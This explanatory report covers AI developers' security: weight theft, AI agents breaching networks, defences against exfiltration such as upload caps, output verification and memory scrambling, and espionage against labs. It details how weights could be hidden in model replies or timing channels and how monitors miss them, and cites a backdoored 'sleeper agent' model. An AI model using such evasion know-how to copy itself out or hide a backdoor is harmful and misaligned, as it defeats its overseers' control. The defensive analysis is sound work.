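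Outsiders can tell little about how secure each company's model weights are. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5 and will probably still do so when AI systems begin to automate AI research. That assessment covers the industry as a whole, not individual companies. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep detailed ratings secret, since publishing them would help attackers as well as the public, but secrecy also makes weak security easy to hide.

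Nevo doubts that competition will lead developers to protect their model weights well enough. If a foreign state stole a model and used it against other countries, the developer would bear only a small part of the harm. A company that spent heavily on security while its competitors did not would also fall behind them.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through another company's software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied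 that it had followed the standards of security research.

Anthropic said that the intruders had not reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access that day. Both sides had an interest in how serious the breach appeared. Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) linked Cathedral to DOGE, the government cost-cutting project led by Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic.

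If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights worked. Developers should separate the two, because hundreds of ordinary business programs are much harder to secure than a few dedicated servers. But the intrusion did not test those servers. Researchers who want to demonstrate a flaw have good reason to stop once they have done so, whereas a spy would continue.

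The business data could help a spy do that. Internal messages can show who works with the weights, and salaries and job offers can show who might be open to a bribe or a better offer. RAND's list of attack vectors includes bribery and suppliers with access to a company's information. A rival that only wanted to recruit Anthropic's engineers, as CXMT recruited Samsung's, could use the same records.

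### Attackers that use AI

Cathedral's agents reached a real company's data. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well such agents attack a simulated network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

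The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier network, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra had needed $429 and 42.6 hours.

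The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that stop the public version from helping hackers. A real company's staff might notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity, as Anthropic apparently did.

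Switching off the safeguards was still realistic for an attacker who had stolen the weights, since they could remove the safeguards too. The test therefore gives some idea of what the thief of such a model would get. Open-weight models pose a similar problem because their users can also remove any restrictions. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, and the AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap.

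Low cost matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with $10,000 could make 59 attempts at $168 each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, since the same model may fail for the same reason each time and every failure can alert the defenders. But a human team of comparable skill could not make 59 attempts for $10,000.

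This weakens the link between an attacker's resources and its abilities, which RAND's classes depend on. If a cheap model lets a small criminal group find unknown software flaws that once took a well-funded team, defences now listed under SL4 would have to move down to SL3 or SL2. RAND warned that its 2024 estimates could change substantially. A company that has met the 2024 checklist for a level may no longer be safe from the attackers that level was meant to stop.

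The models still have limits. The security company Irregular tests whether they can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. Hacking skill does little against locked doors, guards or a network with no outside connection. Developers can also use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, although Nevo expects defenders to be slower because they have to test and approve each change.

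### Whether a model on sale can reach SL5

The main objection to SL5 is that it conflicts with selling access to a model. Customers need to connect to the machines that run the model, which the strictest form of SL5 forbids. RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. They thought serving customers at SL5 would require further research.

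Advocates of SL5 reply that the models most worth stealing may not be on sale. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company that uses its best model to automate its own research. The task force wants companies to prepare the buildings, chips and staff in advance, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to work under these restrictions now. Nevo adds that small secure facilities could run models for government customers and take in any model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

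The reply is convincing for a model that a company uses only internally, but companies do not wait long to release dangerous models. According to Constantin, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model, only days after the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version. An SL5 facility would have protected that model until launch, but copies would then have had to run on machines that customers could reach. Companies might wait longer to release a model that could automate their research, but only if they expected to gain more from the research than from sales.

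Six months is also a long time at the current pace of AI progress. The first success against the institute's weak network came only seven months before GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes against the hard one. If a company waited for clear evidence of danger before switching to SL5, a better model, its own or a competitor's, could arrive before the switch was complete.

SL4 is the more realistic goal for models sold to customers because it allows the connection needed to serve them. It puts the critical protections in hardware, so an attacker who takes over the surrounding software still cannot easily extract the weights. SL4 would stop an insider like Ding and most of the attackers that cheap AI tools are likely to enable, but it would not reliably stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

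## Technical limits on copying weights out of a data centre

An intruder who reaches a model's weights still has to copy them out of the data centre. The files are very large, so a developer can try to slow the copying enough for someone to notice. RAND's SL4 includes hardware limits on outgoing data for this purpose.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to send the weights out over a network is:

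time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × usable bandwidth)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the files. Usable bandwidth is how much data the thief can send per second without being blocked.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out uncompressed over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, which is too little time for most security teams to react.

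A slower theft gives defenders more time to detect it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed probability p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a 100-day theft succeeds 37% of the time. If p is 0.1%, it succeeds 90% of the time, so slowing the thief down achieves little without good monitoring. Assuming a fixed probability probably overstates the defender's chances, since a thief who sends less data each day should be harder to detect.

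### Caps on outgoing data

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping a data centre's total uploads. A cap works even if nobody notices the intruder, as long as separate hardware that the intruder can't reprogram enforces it. It has to cover all the servers together, because 10,000 servers could each send a ten-thousandth of the weights.

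Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. According to its report *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft, and the company expects to lower the limits over time. Anthropic also found that, to set the limits, it had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

A cap on total outbound traffic can't by itself protect a service that sends large amounts of legitimate data. A service that sends a billion replies a day, at 2 kilobytes each, must be allowed to send 2 terabytes daily. A thief who used that whole allowance could copy a 1-terabyte model in 12 hours. Customers would notice if every reply disappeared, but a thief who used only a tenth of the allowance would still finish in five days. The method makes sense only if the total outflow is roughly the same size as the weights, a limitation acknowledged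 in the online discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*.

Caps on outgoing data suit an isolated research network better, because it doesn't serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues rely on them in their draft SL5 standard, which assumes that the weights are much larger than anything researchers need to take out. To keep outputs small, they suggest that a company could send out only the model's answer, without its intermediate reasoning, or have its best model send out a short plan for an experiment that weaker models carry out elsewhere.

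### Separating model servers from the public network

A commercial service can keep its model servers off the public internet. Customers connect to a gateway, which passes their requests to the model servers and returns the replies. The gateway can block any outgoing message that does not match an incoming request. A thief who has broken into the model servers then has to send the weights out as replies to customer accounts, and the company can limit and check those replies.

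The amount of data that can be hidden in a model's output depends heavily on which types of output pass through the gateway. Brown and colleagues estimate that a customer who uses only text receives about 240,000 bits a day, while one who also uses images, half an hour of audio and half an hour of video receives about 9.2 billion, more than 38,000 times as much. They suggest generating audio and images on other machines, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the language model. This would do less for a model that produces speech or video itself, because the servers that hold its weights would have to send out that speech or video too.

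### Making the replies smaller

The cap could be lower if legitimate replies took up less space. Text compresses well because a language model can predict much of it, so the sender has to transmit only what the receiver's model could not predict. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chatbot conversations to 9% of their original size, measured in tokens, by adapting a small model to each subject, and to 18% without the adaptation. The receiver needs the same model to unpack the text, and even a slight numerical difference between the two machines can garble the rest of a message.

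They also tested a much more extreme method, modelled on the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the guarded network drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model inside returns only the ten answers, totalling 10 bits, and the small model revises its draft. A billion exchanges a day would need 1.25 gigabytes. If outgoing data were capped at that amount, a thief using the entire allowance would need 800 days to take 1 terabyte.

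Few customers paying for the large model would accept this method's answers in its place, because their quality is too low. The tests used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one. On the easier benchmarks, the method fixed between 23% and 72% of the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, but the top figure comes from only 12 problems. On the harder benchmarks it fixed 7% to 38%. Much of the gain came from Haiku checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, the method fixed 23% when Opus answered Haiku's questions and 19% when Haiku answered them itself. Opus was also given the correct solution during these tests, which it would not have when answering a customer.

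### Checking that the replies are genuine

A developer can instead leave the replies as they are and check that the model wrote them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token should have come next. A thief who hides data in a reply has to change some of the tokens, and the changes show up when someone repeats the calculation.

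*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting weights hidden in a model's replies. A secure log records every request and reply, along with the random seed and model version. A separate verification server then recalculates a random sample of the replies. It can process a finished reply in a single pass, which takes several times less computing than generating it. If 1% of replies contain detectable hidden data, checking 460 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one.

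The recalculation does not match perfectly even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers, and chips that add them in a different order get slightly different probabilities. In the experiments, this meant that more than one token was possible at about 2% of positions. The verification server therefore estimates how likely a run without interference was to produce each token from the given seed, and flags the unlikely ones.

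A careful thief could still hide data, but only at positions where the server would accept more than one token. Choosing between two acceptable tokens conveys one bit. If 2% of positions allow two choices and the rest allow one, the thief can convey 0.02 bits per token, which is about 0.1% of the roughly 16 bits possible with a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the system on four open-weight models, two from the Llama family (3 billion and 8 billion parameters) and two from the Qwen family (one small, one with 30 billion parameters). Each model answered 500 prompts from real users, in up to 500 tokens per reply. For the largest model, the checks left a thief less than 0.5% of the capacity, which slows theft by a factor of more than 200. They wrongly classed about 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. In our example, 0.5% of 2 terabytes is 10 gigabytes a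 day, so stealing 1 terabyte would take at least 100 days. Only a thief who made perfect use of every opening could reach that rate.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms at this scale. A 2-kilobyte reply has roughly 500 tokens, so if the company checked 1% of a billion daily replies, it would examine 5 billion tokens a day. With an error rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about 500,000 of them. Its security staff would have to look for patterns across customers or machines, and the paper leaves open how best to do that.

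A busy commercial service may also be less predictable than the test machines. When the researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the replies branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machines. More branching gives a thief more room to hide data, unless the company makes its calculations more consistent. Longer prompts slightly weakened detection, and a thief might find prompts that create unusually many points where the reply can branch. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by letting a smaller one propose tokens.

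The calculation also depends on the thief not controlling the log, the seeds, the verification server or the choice of replies to check. A compromised model server could also leak data through the timing of its replies, which a check of the text would miss. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace and closing other such channels. Despite these conditions, the method looks practical. The verification server does not need to be fast, so a company can isolate it much more strictly than the servers that answer customers. It would also detect ordinary faults in those servers, which gives the company a reason to run it even if nobody tries to steal the weights.

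### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues found that a thief could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of performance. In our example, this would cut the time needed to copy them out from 100 days to between one and about six. The researchers also tested three changes to the weights as defences against theft.

The first was extra training to make the weights harder to compress. It made compression only 3–10% harder, which would add less than a day to a six-day theft.

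The researchers also tried changing the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. But the changes follow mathematical rules, and the researchers showed that a thief could largely undo them. They recovered a useful layer of a small model with fairly little effort, though rebuilding the whole model proved much harder.

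The most promising defence was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the company deployed that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip. The researchers could still read the full record after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens. However, that is a small amount of training, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

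If a stolen model turns up, a watermark can show which data centre the copy came from and help the owner prove its case in court, but it does not stop the theft. Watermarking is more likely to deter a company that wants to sell the model than an intelligence agency that would use it in secret.

### Confidential computing

Bandwidth limits do not help against someone who reads the weights directly from the hardware. This is a particular worry when a developer rents chips in another company's data centre. Confidential computing uses hardware features to keep data encrypted except inside a protected processor, so the data centre's owner can run the machine without being able to read the weights.

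On Nvidia's chips, the protection covers the main processor, the GPU and the connection between them, but the weights are not encrypted in the GPU's own memory. Access rules stop unauthorised programs from reading them, but someone who attaches a probe to the hardware might get around those rules. Encrypting this memory would be slow, because the GPU reads weights for every token it produces.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) note in *CloakLM* that even the largest version of the protected area covers only a single rack of machines. Data that travel between racks need separate encryption, and if a model is spread over several machines, one machine without the feature breaks the protection. The researchers say the protection increases delay by 10–20% and that most deployed models run without it.

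Thiergart and colleagues warn that even with approved software, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to get data out, which current chips have no mechanism to prevent. One remedy is to allow only larger blocks of code that the company has checked individually and in combination, though this makes the software more complex.

### CloakLM

CloakLM is software that makes a raw copy of GPU memory harder to use. Normally, a model's layers sit in memory in large unbroken blocks, and a thief can use that order to work out which weights belong where. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across the memory. The serving software keeps a map of where each piece is, so the model runs as before. CloakLM also fills the idle capacity of the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

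Jain and colleagues tested it on Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured no slowdown in the individual steps of generating text. Scattering the memory took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. Performance stayed stable when the software rearranged the memory once every 1,500 steps but fell when it did so much more often. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

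CloakLM aims to make reassembling a model from a memory copy cost more than training a similar model from scratch. In tests, the researchers could reassemble 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. An eight-hour test is far too short to show that CloakLM meets its goal, because a thief who already has the copy can work on it for months, perhaps with better methods than the researchers tried. They also simulated the attack on the connection in software because they lacked the hardware to carry it out.

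CloakLM is therefore best seen as a low-overhead addition to confidential computing. It makes an unencrypted copy less useful, whereas confidential computing makes the copy harder to obtain. CloakLM works only if the machine running the model is secure, since anyone who controls that machine can read the map.

### Administrators, drives and keys

An administrator with the right permissions could bypass many of these protections by raising the cap on outgoing data, altering the log or approving software that copies the weights. An outsider who takes over the administrator's account could do the same. The usual safeguard is to require a second person's approval, and Anthropic lists such a rule among its 2025 protections alongside its bandwidth controls. This rule would not stop two colluding employees or an intruder who controls both accounts.

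Network limits also don't prevent physical theft. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and an employee can carry it out faster than most permitted connections could send the data. To counter attacks on the chips themselves, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that detects tampering and can erase its contents. Drives and backups also need encryption.

Encrypting the weights moves the risk to the keys. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup from a less secure server needs only the key, which may be just 32 bytes long. No practical cap on outgoing data would stop a key that small from being sent out, so the developer has to keep the keys in hardware that uses them without releasing them. The caps also don't stop a customer from training a model on the service's legitimate answers, or an employee from sending out a training recipe a few pages long.

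## Protecting research ideas inside AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments. Encrypting files and capping the data that leaves a company's servers do not protect conversations.

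### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of planting a recording device in its offices around 28 September. A team that searches the offices for listening devices found it, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan about six times that month near the room where it was hidden, which he had no authority to use. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and around 5 October it filmed him looking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

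On 6 November, Alfozan pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). On 24 November, a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

Little is publicly known about what the device recorded because its contents were encrypted. By mid-October, neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the files, but the alleged target was executives' conversations.

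The motive is also unclear. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and baby, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Alfozan's lawyer says the official is the wife's brother-in-law. The defence also says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say they are still investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The judge who granted bail cited insufficient evidence that he spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

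The charge suits this kind of case better than trade secret theft would, because prosecutors do not have to identify a secret or show that OpenAI took reasonable steps to protect it. The charge also covers an attempt to record, so they may not need to decrypt the device.

### How little an idea weighs

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists hidden recording devices among the threats to research ideas. It was published on 20 July 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder. Its definition of an algorithmic insight covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but excludes model weights, raw data and methods that are already public.

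Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that how easily an insight can be stolen depends on its size and complexity, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can observe it in a product. Insights range in size from a useful prompting trick, which may take a few sentences, to a complete training system, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight's value to a thief also depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays useful.

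One of the study's examples is the "Chinchilla" result, published by Google's DeepMind in 2022, on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. Many developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The resulting rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

That rule fits in a text message, but it can change the plan for a very expensive training run. The computing power needed for training is roughly:

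computing operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would have it use the same computing power to train a model with about 63 billion parameters on about 1.3 trillion tokens. The smaller model should perform better and would cost about a third as much to run. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to establish the rule, but a rival could have learned it by overhearing one sentence.

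Knowing what doesn't work is valuable too. An engineer who tells a new employer to drop a line of research may save it months of work, and nothing in the finished product would show that the advice was based on a competitor's research.

### RAND's insight security levels

The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts judged which methods of theft were feasible for each class of attacker and which defences would work. The researchers converted both sets of judgments into scores from 1 to 5 and compared them, which showed where a draft level was too weak or stricter than necessary.

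Only one of the 20 is listed as an expert in AI research, and only one in AI safety. Most of the others specialised in security or human intelligence (spying through people). The study is therefore a better guide to how ideas could leak than to how much the defences would slow research.

It identifies 44 attack vectors, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Five of the six new ones involve seeing, hearing or remembering an idea: watching or listening from outside a building, hiding a device inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and learning from former employees. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks information.

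Hidden devices can work for years. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. American intelligence did not discover it until 1952.

The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. A company's own AI tools can also leak information. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a secret technique to an engineer who is not allowed to open the relevant files. Prosecutors say Alfozan used a "productivity tool" to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where OpenAI's leaders met. Forlini presumes this was an internal tool, in which case OpenAI's own software may have helped him find the room.

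The five insight security levels (ISLs) correspond to the same classes of attackers as the levels for weights. Each level includes the measures below it and assumes that the company also protects the underlying model:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders, private copies of AI models for internal tests | Minimal |
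| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing only with teams that need the information, encrypted devices, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | Small |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives, staff screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Leading state-backed groups | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, soundproof rooms, travel rules, review of publications | Major |
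| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Staff confined to one compartment, government-style clearances, no remote work, separate suppliers, possibly housing on site | Security comes before keeping work going |

ISL3 is meant to stop insiders, but the measures most likely to catch a hidden recorder first appear at ISL4. They include a ban on unapproved electronics in sensitive areas and sensors that detect unexpected radio signals. OpenAI's sweep apparently found the recorder within about two days, so a company can add this kind of protection without adopting all of ISL4.

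The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, and they agreed that insiders and spies were among the main threats. They disagreed about physical security: those from the intelligence community mostly thought shielded and soundproof rooms were essential against foreign states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted the rooms were necessary or worth the cost. They also disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the lost productivity, although neither side denied that the threat was serious or that the measures were expensive.

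### Dividing knowledge into compartments

Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the information they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it the most important principle for protecting insights. They illustrate it with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose her company's training data. Another team has found a much cheaper way to train models, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

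With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends only a summary of how the data affects the results. At ISL3, the summary goes through a monitored channel, which raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material this way.

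At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers write an answer, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then bring the answer to her compartment on a removable drive.

Dividing research secrets into compartments limits how much a single leak reveals. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking everything they know. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If every researcher knows everything, one leak gives a rival all the laboratory's secrets. Dividing the researchers and secrets equally among ten compartments leaves the chance of a leak unchanged but reduces what each leak reveals to a tenth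 of the secrets. The benefit is smaller when a few insights are worth far more than the rest.

From ISL2 upwards, Chen gets roughly the same summary, but asking a follow-up question becomes harder. The British laboratories that tried to copy the TEA laser had a similar problem, because visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. A written summary may omit a detail that neither team realises is important. Strict compartments can therefore hinder a company's own teams in the same way that tacit knowledge hinders its competitors.

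### When a researcher leaves for a competitor

Compartments limit what an employee can take to a competitor, but in California an employer can do little to stop the employee from joining one. State law voids most non-compete agreements, and since 2024 it has explicitly covered agreements signed in other states. California courts have also rejected the argument that people should be kept out of a job because they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets there. TSMC used much the same argument in Taiwan to keep a former research director from managing research at Samsung.

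California employers have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law. In August 2025, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the confidential information taken included source code.

Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's trade-secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). xAI asked for six months to investigate, but Lin replied that it should have done so before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). She dismissed the revised complaint in June and did not let xAI amend it again because continuing would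 be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin distinguished asking a new employee to talk about past work from encouraging them to steal trade secrets. The ruling did not decide whether Li himself took anything.

General skill is not a trade secret, so an engineer who has run reinforcement learning on thousands of chips may use that experience anywhere. The exact unpublished settings of xAI's last training run could still be a trade secret, even if the engineer has no written copy of them. In practice, general skill and trade secrets are hard to separate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not realise that something they know is a company secret.

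Proving that a competitor used a stolen method would be harder still. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article on the blog of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that xAI would have faced this problem if the case had continued. The best evidence would probably be in OpenAI's code and training logs, but courts usually require a plausible claim before they let a company demand such records.

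That rule may protect some companies that use stolen secrets. But without it, any company that lost staff could sue to search a competitor's records and discourage others from leaving. OpenAI made a similar accusation against xAI, calling the request for a six-month pause an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin's decision seems right on the facts xAI presented.

### How much know-how is tacit

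If most of a laboratory's advantage comes from its researchers' skill, stopping leaks of written or spoken ideas will protect only a small part of it. Published research suggests that AI developers can write down a great deal of what they know. The transformer, reinforcement learning from human feedback and the Chinchilla result all spread through papers. Even some of the judgment needed to keep a training run stable has become routine code. Gradient clipping, for example, limits the size of each change to the weights, so one bad batch of data is less likely to ruin a run.

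These examples make AI know-how look easier to write down than it is, because papers do not include techniques that nobody has managed to explain. Few organisations have trained a leading model, even though anyone can read the published methods. This does not show how much of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, because most organisations lack the chips and the money. Training runs provide better evidence, since none of the methods Zhao and colleagues tested could reliably predict which runs would fail.

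Skilled teams can also rediscover secret methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the full training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, R1. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's work may not have been wholly independent. The release of o1 had also shown competitors that the approach worked, which was valuable information in itself.

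The laboratories best able to use a stolen training recipe are also the most likely to discover it on their own, so secrecy often protects only a head start of a few months.

### What stricter secrecy costs

A few months can still be valuable. RAND suggests that an efficient training recipe could save hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. A state with fewer chips could use stolen techniques to make up part of the difference. Some methods for improving a finished model are also cheap enough for a small group to apply to an open-weight model. That is a reason to keep a technique secret if it makes weapons easier to build.

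Laboratories have to weigh these benefits against slower research. If security rules slowed a laboratory's work by 10%, it would end the year about five weeks behind (52 × 0.1). The rules would preserve its lead only if they delayed competitors by more than five weeks. The slowdown might be worthwhile for an insight that would stay secret for two years, but not for one that others would find within a month. The 10% is hypothetical, and RAND does not estimate the real figure. Without an estimate, it is hard to justify ISL4 or ISL5 for all of a laboratory's research on competitive grounds alone.

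Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny of safety harder. RAND's study relies on published safety research, citing Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments to explain the danger of tampered training data. In those experiments, a model wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If Anthropic had kept the result secret, other developers might have continued to trust that training.

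Exempting safety research would not fully solve the problem, because safety methods can also have commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models both better behaved and more useful, so a company could have classified it as a valuable secret. Reviews of publications and social media, which begin at ISL4, would also let managers block embarrassing findings. RAND includes whistleblower protection starting at ISL2, but employees may be reluctant to use it at a company that monitors communications and asks about personal relationships.

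A better approach would be to reserve the strictest controls for a few insights. RAND suggests a company could separate techniques that improve AI generally from those specific to dangerous capabilities. ISL2 seems sensible for almost all unpublished research, since it costs little and would have prevented Chen's colleague from posting the whole recipe. The most dangerous or longest-lasting secrets could justify stronger measures.

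Staff may also leave if the rules become too strict. At ISL5, researchers could not work from home, might need permission to travel and might have to live on site. A company could also limit its most sensitive work to people with one country's security clearance, which would exclude many foreign researchers. Those who left would still remember much of their work, and in California they would generally be free to join a competitor. A laboratory that introduced these rules to stop leaks could therefore lose more of its know-how through resignations.

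## Copying a model by training on its answers

An AI developer that guards its weights and research can still supply its rivals with training material, because it sells its model's answers. A competitor can collect those answers and train its own model to imitate them, which developers call distillation. The competitor can buy as many written examples of what the original model can do as it can afford, but they don't reveal how the model works.

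### From prompts to a trained student

The company first chooses prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers. It then filters the answers, for instance by running the code or comparing results with known solutions, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce those that remain.

For each answer, the training software calculates:

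loss = −Σ log p(next token)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, based on the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds 2.30 to the loss if the student gave it a 10% chance, and 0.11 if the student gave it a 90% chance. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss.

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, whose method uses more information. Their student learns from the probability q that the teacher gives to every possible token:

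loss = −Σ Σ q(token) × log p(token)

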